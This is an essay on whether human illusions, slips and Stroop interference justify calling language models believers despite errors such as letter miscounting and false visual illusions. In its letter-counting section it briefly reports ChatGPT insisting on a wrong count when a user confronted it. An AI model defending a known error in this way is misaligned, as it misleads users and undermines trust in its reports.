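# Human illusions, slips and brain damage as a precedent for calling language models believers and agents

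## The argument from human error

People explain what others do by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. For example, a man carries an umbrella because he thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. "Intentional description" here means any explanation or prediction of this sort, including one that appeals to someone's character. Ordinary life would be unmanageable without such descriptions, but they sometimes fail. People see illusions that they know to be illusions, pour orange juice into their coffee, and, after certain strokes, deny that a paralysed arm is paralysed.

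A language model is a neural network that engineers train to continue text and then, usually, train further to act as an assistant. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many users have said that a language model "thinks" the meeting is on Tuesday or "wants" to be helpful. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether any of this is true. Sceptics often point to the models' mistakes, some of which look too strange to come from anything that believes or understands. The usual answer, which works better for some mistakes than for others, is that people make strange mistakes too, and nobody concludes that people have no beliefs.

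### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagined playing chess against a computer and asked how to predict its next move.

Someone who knows a chess computer's program can work out its next move by following the instructions. This is the design stance, in which one predicts what a system will do from how it is meant to work, assuming its parts work properly. Most people take this stance towards a typewriter or a box of matches. An engineer could also, in principle, take the physical stance and work out the move from the machine's electrical state and the laws of physics, but for chess this would be hopelessly laborious. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns ("it isn't plugged in").

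The best chess programs of 1971 were too complicated for their designers to predict from the design. To predict a move, one had to ask which move would be best, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the computer's information about the board and its opponent. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It treats the computer as a rational agent, but only in the sense that its design is optimal for its goals. He argued that the calculation is the same whether one ascribes "beliefs" or "belief-analogues" to the computer, and that one chooses a stance for practical reasons. He did not claim that the computer really has beliefs. Interpretationism goes further and holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough.

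A design-stance prediction fails when a part breaks, but an intentional prediction can fail even when every part works, because the design was never optimal. Dennett warned of "short-circuit falsifications" that nobody could foresee from the intentional stance. For example, if a strong chess program had a bug that made it overlook bishops on one square, an opponent could not predict the resulting blunder by reasoning about good chess.

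People do not drop the intentional stance at the first such surprise. As Dennett observed, we first adjust the information or the goals that we ascribe: he must not have heard, she must not know English. Only in extreme cases do we give up on reasons and manage someone by known patterns of response, as an asylum attendant might with a patient who compulsively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. (Stephen Stich, another philosopher, objected that ordinary people fall short of Dennett's rationality all the time.)

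In this report, a leak is behaviour that an otherwise successful intentional description fails to predict and that we have to explain by the system's construction or training. A false belief alone is not a leak, since a woman who misses her train because she misread the timetable acts as we would expect from her belief. But if she keeps reaching for a light switch that she knows the electrician moved last month, her reaching is a leak because her beliefs don't predict it.

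### The r's in "strawberry"

Letter counting is the best-known case in which an intentional description of language models fails. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that in late 2024 most models answered 2 when asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The same models could spell the word and count to three, and they appeared to be trying to help. An intentional description based on those facts predicts the answer 3.

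The usual explanation starts with the tokenizer, a program that cuts text into chunks, or tokens, before the network receives it. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which chooses chunks by frequency, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. The method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new chunk until the vocabulary is full. Each chunk has a number, and the network works from a list of values attached to that number. The number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the chunk contains two r's. The model has to have learned that from its training text, much as a person who hears the word has to remember how it is spelled.

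Learning a word's spelling from its tokens is difficult because the same word can be divided in several ways. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer divides "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", but "STRAWBERRY" into "ST", "RAW", "B" and "ERRY". A leading space or a bracket changes the division again. The paper's short list of variants uses 22 different tokens, and a model must learn how all of them relate to one spelling.

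Rabe and colleagues also tested the explanation by experiment. They trained pairs of small models on the same data in the same order, but in one model of each pair they added spelling information to every token. In the largest pair, with roughly 800 million parameters each, the ordinary model answered 2 to the strawberry question and the other answered 3. Across 2,450 counting questions, the spelling information raised accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4%. Hidden letters therefore cause some of the errors, at least in models this small. But they can hardly be the only cause, since the model with the spelling information still got nearly three in four questions wrong.

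Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, attributed that difficulty to counting. Errors in their tests clustered on letters that occur more than once in a word, and they concluded that tokenization plays no fundamental role. They also mention that, because most letters occur in a given word once or not at all, a model may favor the answers that were most common in its training. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on counting the r's in 7,790 English words and found a significant failure rate, so the problem is not limited to "strawberry".

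The failure was easy to fix. The *Primer* reports that ChatGPT gave the right answer when the user first asked for the letters in order and then for the number of r's in that list. Once the model has written the letters out separately, it can count them. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, got the question right without help in about 22 seconds.

In November 2025 Rabe and colleagues found that the leading models answered the famous letter-counting question correctly but made mistakes on slight variations of it. Google's Gemini got it wrong when the word was misspelled with an extra r and a stray parenthesis was added. The researchers also found signs that developers had trained recent models on the question, so a correct answer to it is poor evidence that a model can count letters. Results on new material are better evidence. *SyntaxBench* (2026)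 reports counts by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, after four worked examples. On 200 random strings, its valid answers contained no errors. On 200 English items, the average error was 0.07 of a letter, and the spread shows that a few answers were wrong. Yet in September 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) described a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounts the e's in a word and then defends its answer to the point of absurdity.

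### The robustness strategy and the reply

What should anyone conclude from such a mistake about the rest of what a model does? Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, describe a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everybody else's. The tutor will start to wonder whether the student ever understood arithmetic or had merely memorised the questions. Sceptics about language models reason in the same way, and Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy. It has three steps:

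1. If a model has a cognitive capacity C, it should perform robustly on any type of task for which C is enough.
2. The model fails at some task of that type.
3. So we should lower our confidence that the model has C, because C is no longer the best explanation even of its successes.

The third step is the damaging one because it reinterprets the cases that went well. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the more careful sceptic's reason for taking it. On this view, models succeed on cases close to their training examples and fail on cases further away, and small changes of wording expose the difference. A model that gets "strawberry" right and a misspelt "strawberry" wrong fits this description uncomfortably well.

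Grzankowski and colleagues answer that the third step goes through only if no equally good explanation of the failure leaves C in place. Much of their support comes from human psychology. People commit the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. After studying a list with "bed", "rest" and "tired" on it, they confidently remember the word "sleep", which was never there. Psychologists take such results as clues to how people judge and remember. Written out as premises, the reply runs roughly as follows:

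1. People systematically fail at some tasks for which they have the capacity.
2. We do not conclude that they lack the capacity if something else, such as a mental short cut or a limit of perception, explains the failure at least as well.
3. Some failures of language models have explanations of that kind.
4. We should judge machines by the standards we apply to people, unless some relevant difference calls for others.
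5. So those failures do not, by themselves, show that a model lacks the capacity.

Few people would dispute the first two premises. The third needs support case by case, and for letter counting Grzankowski and colleagues provide it by noting that models process text as tokens. A model without direct access to letters has something closer to a perceptual limit than a defect of reasoning. They offer the similarity between false memories and models' confident fabrications only as suggestive evidence. They also accept that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence that a model lacks a capacity.

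The fourth premise hides a difficulty that a little arithmetic brings out. By Bayes' rule, a failure changes the odds that a system has capacity C like this:

odds after = odds before × P(failure if it has C) ÷ P(failure if it lacks C)

If a failure is equally likely with or without the capacity, it is no evidence either way. A model's failure on a question about letters that its input does not show comes close to this. Now suppose a failure is four times as likely in a system that lacks the capacity as in one that has it. If we start out 99.9% sure that a person has the capacity, the failure lowers our confidence to 99.6%. If we start out undecided about a language model, the same failure lowers it from 50% to 20%. The same standard of evidence leads to very different conclusions because we were already nearly certain about the person. A model's error therefore cannot be excused merely because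 it resembles a human one. We also need an explanation of why a system that has the capacity would be likely to fail in that way.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished competence, which is what a system is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. A nervous student may fail an exam despite knowing the material, and someone who cheats can pass without knowing it. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define both terms without assuming human knowledge. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

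They point out that researchers readily accept that a model can pass a test without having the competence, but much less readily accept that it can fail the test despite having it. They call overlooking the second possibility a form of anthropocentric bias. It comes from neglecting auxiliary factors, which are influences on performance that are not part of the competence being tested.

Some of these are demands of the task itself. Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model tracks English grammar. One was to ask the model which of two sentences was better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". The other was to check which sentence the model treated as more probable. The second method often gave better results, because the first also required the model to judge grammar explicitly. Counting can also interfere. Models that solved puzzles about sequences of letters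 did worse when experimenters shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop to show that the models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do badly.

Another factor is how much computation a model can do before it must answer. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens lets it do more. The same model can fail a problem when it has to answer immediately but solve it when it can write out intermediate steps.

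Millière and Rathkopf also describe mechanistic interference, where one process inside a network gets in the way of another. Small networks that learn to add on a clock face (where 9 plus 5 makes 2) can contain a general method for the sum and still give wrong answers, because memorised answers interfere until later training removes them. Something similar may happen when models count characters. The title of a 2026 study of this task, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, suggests that the model encodes something useful early on and suppresses it later.

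A determined defender could find an auxiliary factor behind every failure. To help with this problem, Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the cause of the failure lies in the parts and operations that produce success or somewhere else in the system. The most direct way to find out is to look inside the network. An easier way is to remove the suspected obstacle and see whether performance returns, as it did when ChatGPT listed the letters first. Even then the result is open to revision, and Millière and Rathkopf say the same of successes.

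### Cappelen and Dever on model errors

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the boldest use of human error. They think the models have the full set of mental states, and their *Going Whole Hog* defends the thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). They call the inference from poor performance to the absence of a mind the "Performance–Existence Fallacy". Children give irrelevant answers, make things up and wander off, and no one doubts that they think.

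Their examples of model failure are mostly from older systems. ChatGPT told them about a man who had crossed the English Channel on foot, then immediately explained why nobody can. An early model solved 1% of a set of block-stacking puzzles, while people solved 78%. ChatGPT was also given the old riddle of the farmer, the fox, the chicken and the grain, but with a boat big enough for everything, and it still took them across one at a time. Cappelen and Dever reply that humans fail in all these ways and more. Nobody can reasonably demand perfection, so the sceptic has to show that models go *too* wrong, and could try to do this in several ways.

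One objection to calling language models believers and agents is that they make too many mistakes. Cappelen and Dever answer that success rates keep improving and depend on who picks the tasks. An eight-year-old would do very well on a planning test if every question were about how to eat a sweet. Both points are right, but a sceptic can still name a set of tasks in advance and say why those are the ones that matter.

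Some of the models' mistakes may seem too wild to compare with human error, but a wild answer can have an ordinary explanation. Someone who says that the capital of Missouri is St. Louis has made an error, while someone who answers "Only on Tuesdays" seems not to have understood the question. The second answer makes sense, though, if the speaker thought the question was about a yoga class. Cappelen and Dever look for similar explanations for models. They suggest that ChatGPT fails the farmer's riddle because, like some students, it reads too fast. When they told it to read carefully and not to assume that it knew the puzzle, it put everything in the boat, which supports this explanation. For the Channel crossing, they propose that ChatGPT has a powerful compulsion to do what users ask, and so produces nonsense when a question has no good answer. This may be true, but they report no test of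 it, and it would explain almost any nonsense equally well.

The objection is hardest to answer when the mistakes are on easy tasks. Someone who slips when adding 3477 and 2508 may still be able to add, but someone who says that 1 and 1 make 3 may not. Cappelen and Dever reply that a case is easy only relative to normal conditions. Human vision errs when someone looks into a hollow mask, because it evolved among faces that bulge outwards. A language model was designed and trained rather than evolved, and that history may determine which conditions are normal for it.

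This argument has some force, but if "abnormal conditions" just means the conditions under which a model fails, no failure could ever count against the model. One needs to identify the abnormal condition independently of the failure it excuses. Letter counting meets that requirement, since anyone who inspects a tokenizer can expect trouble with letters before testing the model, but other failures may not. Cappelen and Dever deny that their argument can excuse every failure, and they withhold mental states from ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, because the trick behind its conversation was narrow and inflexible. They think that when an ability fails, one can either keep attributing it and call it fallible or attribute a weaker ability instead, and that the better choice is whichever explains and predicts more overall.

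### What the reply can prove

The reply from human error shows at most that leaks are not enough to refute the claim that language models have beliefs. It gives no reason to think that they do. Pocket calculators also go wrong for reasons unrelated to their arithmetic, and no one credits them with beliefs for that reason.

The positive case has to come from elsewhere. Grzankowski and colleagues start from the widespread habit of attributing mental states to models, which they treat as evidence that other findings can overturn. They limit their case to undemanding states, such as belief in the sense of an internal state with the right content and the right effects on behaviour, and urge more caution about consciousness. For an interpretationist, having beliefs is a matter of being predictable by them, so every leak makes a model less of a believer, and it becomes important to test whether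 the model's beliefs stay stable. Any such beliefs may also not be the network's own, since on the persona selection model they belong to a character that the network has learned to play.

Much therefore turns on the details of each failure, and four questions bring out the ones that matter.

1. **Can an intentional description absorb the failure?** Dennett's first repair was to change the information ascribed. "It can't see the letters" is a repair of that sort, and it explains why a model might miscount. To explain why a bracket or a capital letter changes the answer, one has to bring in the tokenizer.
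2. **How often does it happen?** A rare lapse costs an intentional description little. For letters the rate varies enormously with the model and with whether it works through the word before answering.
3. **Does the failure make sense given the system's situation, or is it arbitrary?** A miscount of hidden letters makes sense in a way that a miscount of letters written out one by one would not.
4. **Can others cause it at will, and can the system recover?** Rabe and colleagues needed only a few attempts to trip up the leading models. Recovery used to take one sensible follow-up question, but the user in Landymore's story confronted ChatGPT with its mistake and got a defence of the wrong number.

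## Visual illusions in people and in vision-language models

Cappelen and Dever's hollow mask is one of many objects and pictures that fool people with healthy vision. The Müller-Lyer illusion is probably the one psychologists have studied most, and it is philosophers' favourite example of someone seeing a thing one way and believing another. If a person can misjudge the lengths of two lines without anyone doubting that she has beliefs, perhaps a model can too. But first we need to know exactly what goes wrong when a person misjudges them.

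### Two lines with fins

The German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published the figure in 1889. It consists of two lines of the same length. The first has ordinary arrowheads at its ends, and the second has backwards arrowheads, whose fins spread outwards. The second line looks longer.

Psychologists measure the effect by changing the length of one line until it reaches the point of subjective equality, where the two lines look equally long. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) describes an experiment by Suzuki and Arashida in which the lines looked equal when one was 28% longer than the other.

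Nobody has a complete explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion. Müller-Lyer thought that viewers take in the fins along with the line. In a later version, the visual system averages over the whole figure, which is longer from tip to tip when the fins spread outward. Other researchers think that the fins make people misplace the ends of the lines, that early vision blurs the fine detail, or that the eyes overshoot. The psychologist Richard Gregory thought that the fins act as depth cues. Outspread fins resemble the far corner of a room, arrowheads resemble the near corner of a building, and on his account the visual system enlarges whatever it registers as further away. Several of these mechanisms may operate at once. All of these explanations take Dennett's design stance, since they appeal to how the visual system works and not to what the viewer believes about the lines.

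### Fodor on seeing and believing

Someone who has watched another person measure the lines, and knows they are equal, still sees one as longer. In the 1980s, the philosopher Jerry Fodor took this as important evidence that vision is a module, a specialised mechanism that works with little or no access to the rest of what a person knows. He called this restricted access informational encapsulation.

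McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*, describe two separate processes. The visual module produces an appearance, which Fodor called observation. Another process then forms a belief, and can draw on everything the person knows, including the result of measuring the lines.

Fodor used this distinction in an argument with Paul Churchland about science. Churchland held that our theories thoroughly shape our perception. If so, scientists with rival theories may be unable to settle their differences by observation. Fodor replied that what people know often doesn't change how things look to them, so the rivals can agree about what they observe. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later used the same illusion to distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. He advised learning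 to distrust one's impression of the length of any line with fins on it, which prevents the mistake even though one line still looks longer.

### Does everyone see it?

Fodor also thought that the arrangement was largely innate, but evidence from the 1960s counted against this. Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits had researchers show drawings of the illusion to nearly 2,000 people in more than a dozen societies. Adults in Evanston, Illinois, judged the lines equal only when one was about 19% longer than the other. For San foragers in the Kalahari the figure was 1%, and for Suku children in the Congo it was zero. Segall and his colleagues suggested that people who grow up around buildings with square corners learn to see the fins as signs of depth.

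McCauley and Henrich use these numbers to argue against Fodor. They distinguish synchronic penetration, in which a new belief changes what someone sees within seconds, from diachronic penetration, in which learning changes it over weeks or years. They grant that nobody has shown synchronic penetration for the Müller-Lyer figure. But they argue that the differences between societies show diachronic penetration at some point in the first twenty years of life, and that most people in history were probably not susceptible to the illusion at all.

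Amir and Firestone think this is almost certainly false. Some of their best evidence comes from animals. Experimenters trained guppies, raised in a tank with gravel and plants, to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When shown the Müller-Lyer figure, the fish went to the line that looks longer to us. The illusion also survives when dots replace the lines, and it works by touch. Blindfolded people who traced raised versions of the figure with a finger misjudged the lines by about 30%, and people blind from birth make the same error.

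One study tested nine children in north India, aged 8 to 16, who had been blind with cataracts since early infancy. Surgeons replaced the lens in one eye, and two days later, soon after the patch came off, every child saw the illusion in every version of the figure. Critics have objected that the sample is tiny and the measure crude. Amir and Firestone answer that nine out of nine would happen by chance only once in 512 tries. The result is enough to show that the illusion can arise without years of looking at corners. But the children said only which line was longer, not by how much, so experience may still make the illusion stronger or weaker.

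The original data have problems too. Segall's team threw out respondents whose answers looked confused or biased, and in some samples this removed more than half of the respondents. If the team had kept everyone, the Zulu sample would have come closer to the Western ones. One administrator admitted feeling an urge to correct people who gave unexpected answers. Most of the supposedly uncarpentered societies lived in rectangular houses.

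Culture may matter more for other illusions. In *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared city dwellers in Britain and the United States with people in a Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages. They report profound differences, including in the café wall illusion, where straight lines between offset rows of tiles look tilted. But a comparison of people in China and the United States, described in Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, found no strong difference in the Ebbinghaus illusion, where a circle looks bigger among small circles than among large ones.

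Both sides accept that an adult who sees the Müller-Lyer illusion goes on seeing it after measuring the lines, so their dispute doesn't affect Fodor's distinction between seeing and believing. The illusion's origin does affect the comparison with models. If people had learned to see the illusion from living among carpentered shapes, it would be an error picked up from their surroundings, much as a model picks up errors from its training data. The evidence from guppies and the Indian children weakens that parallel.

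### Is the illusion a leak?

Suppose a carpenter measures the two lines and says, "They look unequal, but I know they're equal." She has given a good intentional description of herself. From it we can predict that she will answer "equal" when asked for the lengths, cut two equal pieces of wood to match them, and point to the line with the outspread fins when asked which looks longer. We need a theory of vision to explain why that line looks longer, but we also need one to explain why grass looks green. We can predict everything she does here from her beliefs, so the illusion is not a case where describing her in terms of beliefs fails.

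This makes the illusion a weaker precedent than it first seems. Someone defending language models against the sceptic needs a human case in which beliefs fail to predict behaviour but we are still right to attribute them, and the carpenter's beliefs do predict what the carpenter does.

Perhaps the better precedent is a viewer who is fooled by the illusion. Someone who has never seen the figure will say that one line is longer and believe it. But this is an ordinary false belief, like the misread timetable, and her answer follows from how the lines look to her. The same is true of illusions outside the laboratory. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) mentions witnesses who misjudge a distance, and converging road markings that engineers paint to make drivers feel that they are going faster. The drivers slow down, which is sensible if they think they are speeding.

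Illusions can fool people even when they have been warned. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, showed illusions to 52 people and asked how each figure looked and how it really was. They told people to disregard the appearance when answering the second question. Even so, the most common answer to that question was wrong for 37.5% of the illusions, and colour illusions accounted for many of these errors. These errors are also false beliefs. Without a ruler or a colour meter, a person has little to go on except how the figure looks.

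A leak would require someone who acts against what she knows, such as a driver who understands the trick with the road markings, reads a safe speed off the speedometer and brakes anyway. There may be such drivers, but Fodor's subject does not act against what she knows, since she has seen the lines measured and says that they are equal.

### Ullman's false illusions

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Typically, a network called a visual encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. Another component converts these lists into a form that the language model can process alongside the tokens of the question. So when someone asks which of two lines is longer, the answer may depend on the picture, on what the model has learned from text, or on both. Many textbooks and websites show famous illusions with their solutions.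 If a model answers that the lines are equal and that this is the Müller-Lyer illusion, it may have compared the lines or it may only have recognised the figure.

The psychologist Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, found a neat way to tell these apart. Ullman took ten well-known illusions and drew a false version of each, which resembles the original but has nothing deceptive about it. The ten were:

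- the Müller-Lyer lines and the Ebbinghaus circles;
- the café wall;
- a white grid with phantom grey blobs at its crossings;
- the drawing that one can see as a duck or a rabbit;
- an elephant with an unclear number of legs;
- the Kanizsa triangle, which people see although only its corners are marked;
- two squares of the same grey, one of which seems lighter because of a shadow;
- the Cornsweet edge, which makes equally bright blocks look different;
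- circles of one colour that seem to differ because of coloured stripes.

In the false versions, one line was far longer than the other, the grid contained actual grey blobs, and the duck was an ordinary duck. Ullman also drew a plain control image for every illusion except the elephant, to check that a model could answer the question.

Ullman tested eight models and gave a point for any answer that a person might give. For the genuine illusions, that meant either falling for the illusion or explaining it. The three strongest models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, recognised the genuine illusions but also reported most of the false ones, and some of the control images, as illusions. The other five did poorly on everything, so we can learn little from their mistakes.

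Ullman then repeated the questions, prefacing them with the words "In the following visual illusion". The three leading models now treated all or nearly all of the false illusions as real ones. This result counts less against the models than the first, because the user had told them something untrue and a cooperative listener tends to believe what people say. Still, most people would trust their eyes over the caption if one line were several times as long as the other.

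Ullman concedes that some people might glance at a false illusion and say "oh I know this one", but they would see their mistake on a closer look. The study tested no human participants, and Ullman alone scored the answers. Shinozaki and colleagues later tested people, and the majority answered correctly for every false illusion.

In that experiment, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly on 75% of the genuine illusions, better than the human majority's 62.5%. Shinozaki and colleagues then looked at the false versions of only the illusions it had got right. On these, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly only 14% of the time, and Claude 3.5 never did. The models' usual mistake was to repeat the textbook answer to the genuine illusion, saying that one circle looked bigger but the two were really the same size, when one was in fact bigger.

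In a further check, the researchers removed the surrounding circles and other misleading elements. GPT-4o's score rose to 52%, as one would expect if those elements had triggered the memorised solution. Claude's rose to only 12%, so it seems to have had a more general difficulty with these shapes, or a habit of answering "the same".

### Memory and eyesight in later models

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, January 2026) measured how much of models' trouble with illusions came from memory. The researchers altered 27 illusions by degrees so that the true answer changed, and made matching pairs of control images without the misleading elements. A model scored only if it answered both "are they the same?" and "are they different?" correctly, so it got no credit for always saying yes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 15 models.

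| Model | Classic illusion | Altered illusion | Control | Altered control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 | 0.13 |

The last column is a ratio that the researchers call the illusion multiplier:

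R = change in accuracy on the illusions ÷ change in accuracy on the controls

For GPT-5, accuracy fell by 87.3 points on the illusions and by 44.3 on the controls, so R is 1.97. A value well above 1 suggests that a memorised answer is overriding the picture. A low value suggests a different cause, which for the small Qwen model is poor visual perception. Haiku's value is low because its accuracy on the illusions barely changed. Average accuracy would have hidden these differences, since the first four models each get about 48% of the illusion questions right.

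GPT-5's visual perception was also imperfect, as its score on the altered controls shows, but poor perception cannot explain a score of 4.5%. Many of the models also kept giving the old answer even when the alteration was large enough for people to notice it about 95% of the time.

To defend the idea that such a model has beliefs, one can try Dennett's repair and say that GPT-5 mistook the picture for the classic figure, believed that the lines in the classic figure are equal, and answered accordingly. This explanation makes GPT-5 like Cappelen and Dever's hasty student, and Ullman makes the same connection by comparing false illusions with altered riddles. If haste causes the error, telling the model to look carefully should fix it. Sun and colleagues told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points on the altered figures,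 so it could detect the differences, but fell by 84 points on the classic figures.

This is a strange sort of recovery, because GPT-5 seems to have swapped one blanket answer for another, whereas a careful student would get both kinds of figure right. But GPT-5 might have been reporting an illusion. A person told to ignore what she knew about the Müller-Lyer figure and judge only by eye would also say that the lines were unequal. We can't tell from the scores, because a model that just answered "different" more often would produce the same pattern. Until someone finds out which it was, we have to explain the swap by GPT-5's training and count it as a leak.

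A 2026 competition asked for ways to help existing models answer questions about seven classic illusions without retraining them. One entry, *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026), edits each picture to weaken or remove the misleading parts, much as a person might cover the fins in the Müller-Lyer illusion, and names the illusion in the prompt. This may well improve the answers, but it doesn't change how the model weighs memory against what is in the picture.

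Another way to stop models from answering from memory is to avoid famous drawings. For *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 650 unedited photographs of misleading scenes and wrote over 3,000 questions about them. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 59%. These scores show that the models' near-perfect answers about textbook figures are a poor guide to how well they interpret a deceptive scene. They don't show that the models see worse than people do at a glance, because the researchers kept only photographs that had misled their human annotators.

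### What is and what looks

None of this shows whether anything looks longer to a model. The closest test so far is Watanabe (2026), *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*. Watanabe drew new versions of 25 illusions, so that no model could have seen those exact pictures. Some drawings reversed the misleading elements, for instance by swapping the fins between the two lines, and others left them out. Watanabe asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without extended thinking, which line *is* longer and which line *looks* longer. Watanabe then repeated the second question after giving various hints and finally the true answer, and collected 460,800 answers in all.

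When asked about the facts, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku gave it 3% of the time with thinking and 13% without. When asked about appearance, the models went back to giving illusory answers, and they still did so between 71% and 89% of the time after the prompt had stated that the lines were the same length. Fodor's subject, who knows the measurements but still sees one line as longer, would answer the same way.

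The wording of that last question ("Even so, which line looks longer?") invites the model to pick a side, so Watanabe used a measure that corrects for this:

D = answers naming the side that the illusion favours ÷ all answers naming a side

A model that always answers "top" gets a D of 0.5, because the reversed drawings move the illusion to the other side. Sonnet with thinking averaged 0.81 on the plain question about appearance and 0.85 after being told the truth. On the Müller-Lyer figure, it scored 1.00 both times. The models answered "same" when the fins were missing and picked the longer line when the lengths really differed by 10%. Haiku without thinking stayed close to chance.

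When the prompt included the false claim that the shorter-looking line was slightly longer, over 80% of Sonnet's answers that named a side still matched the illusion. On drawings without the misleading elements, its answers mostly agreed with the same false claim.

This seems much like the human gap between how things look and what a person believes, but a model could produce all of it from a sentence in a textbook. If its training data included the statement that the line with outspread fins looks longer, the model would only need to find the outspread fins, which it could do just as well in a new or reversed drawing. Watanabe accepts that the data can't be used to distinguish such learned descriptions from something like a perceptual illusion.

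The models seem to have been reciting at least some of the time. For several figures, they gave the illusory answer even when the drawing contained no illusion. They reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of trials in which the corner pieces of the Kanizsa figure faced outwards, although people see no triangle in that arrangement. They also said that two non-illusory patterns shimmered or moved. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' thinking before they replied included the name of the illusion and its "typical" answer.

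Reciting textbook results does not explain all of Sonnet's answers, though. The Ponzo illusion, in which two equal bars between converging lines look unequal, appears in the same textbooks, yet Sonnet's answers about it leaned in no consistent direction. If Sonnet were only repeating the famous result, it should have done so here too.

### An experiment that would show the gap

A better experiment would measure the size of the illusion as well as its direction, because a textbook rule gives only the direction. One could lengthen the line with the arrowheads step by step, ask the model each time which line looks longer, and find the point at which its answer changes. People's answers change when that line is around 28% longer than the other, and Müller-Lyer noticed that the effect depends on the angle of the fins. If the model's turning point moved with the angle and length of the fins as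 people's does, over hundreds of drawings, reciting the textbook rule would be a poor explanation of its answers. Watanabe's drawing program can already vary both, but the experiment would also need human volunteers looking at the same pictures, which Watanabe's study did not have.

Researchers could go further and invent illusions that no book describes. They would first measure the effect on people and keep the results private, then test a model trained before the illusions existed.

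Researchers should also be able to look for the illusion inside the model. They could train a probe, a simple program, to estimate the length of plain lines from the visual encoder's output, then test it on lines with fins. If the probe overestimated the line with outspread fins, the distortion would already be present in the visual part of the system, before any textbook knowledge in the language model could affect it. This result is plausible because Yang and colleagues report that image classifiers trained only to recognise objects in photographs sometimes respond to illusions of size and brightness much as people do, although they have never processed a sentence about illusions.

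The last step would be to correct the distorted length inside the network and ask the model again how the lines look and how they actually are. If only the first answer changed, we would have good reason to say that one line looks longer to the model even though it knows that the line isn't longer. If neither answer changed, the model would more likely have a belief about how the figure looks to *people*, as a colour-blind man can correctly believe that a red sock and a green one look different to others.

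## The Stroop task in people and in models

The Stroop task is a better example of a leak than the Müller-Lyer illusion. People who take it understand what the experimenter wants and try to do it, yet they hesitate and sometimes say the wrong word, and their beliefs and desires don't explain why. Someone who looks at the Müller-Lyer lines still does what her beliefs predict.

### Stroop's experiments

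The task comes from Stroop (1935), *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*. Stroop printed sheets of 100 words, using only "red", "blue", "green", "brown" and "purple". No word appeared in the colour it named, and each appeared equally often in the other four.

Seventy students first read the words aloud from these sheets and from sheets printed in black. The coloured ink slowed them by only 2.3 seconds per 100 words, which Stroop did not consider a reliable difference. A hundred other students ignored the words and named the ink colours, and for comparison also named the colours of solid squares. They took 63.3 seconds for 100 squares and 110.3 seconds for 100 words, which is 74% longer, or almost half a second extra per item.

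Stroop told the students to correct their mistakes, and they left few uncorrected. On the conflicting sheets, 59% of the students left an average of 2.6 errors in 200 answers, which is about one error in 130 answers across the whole group.

Modern experiments usually show one word at a time and record how long each answer takes. *Pulse Focus* (2026) analyses data from 466 adults. Conflict between word and ink delayed their answers by 114 milliseconds on average, and accuracy stayed above 95%. Stroop's longer delay includes the time students spent correcting themselves, which may account for some of the difference. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, use data from another 521 people, who were right 97.6% of the time when word and ink matched and 92.5% when they conflicted.

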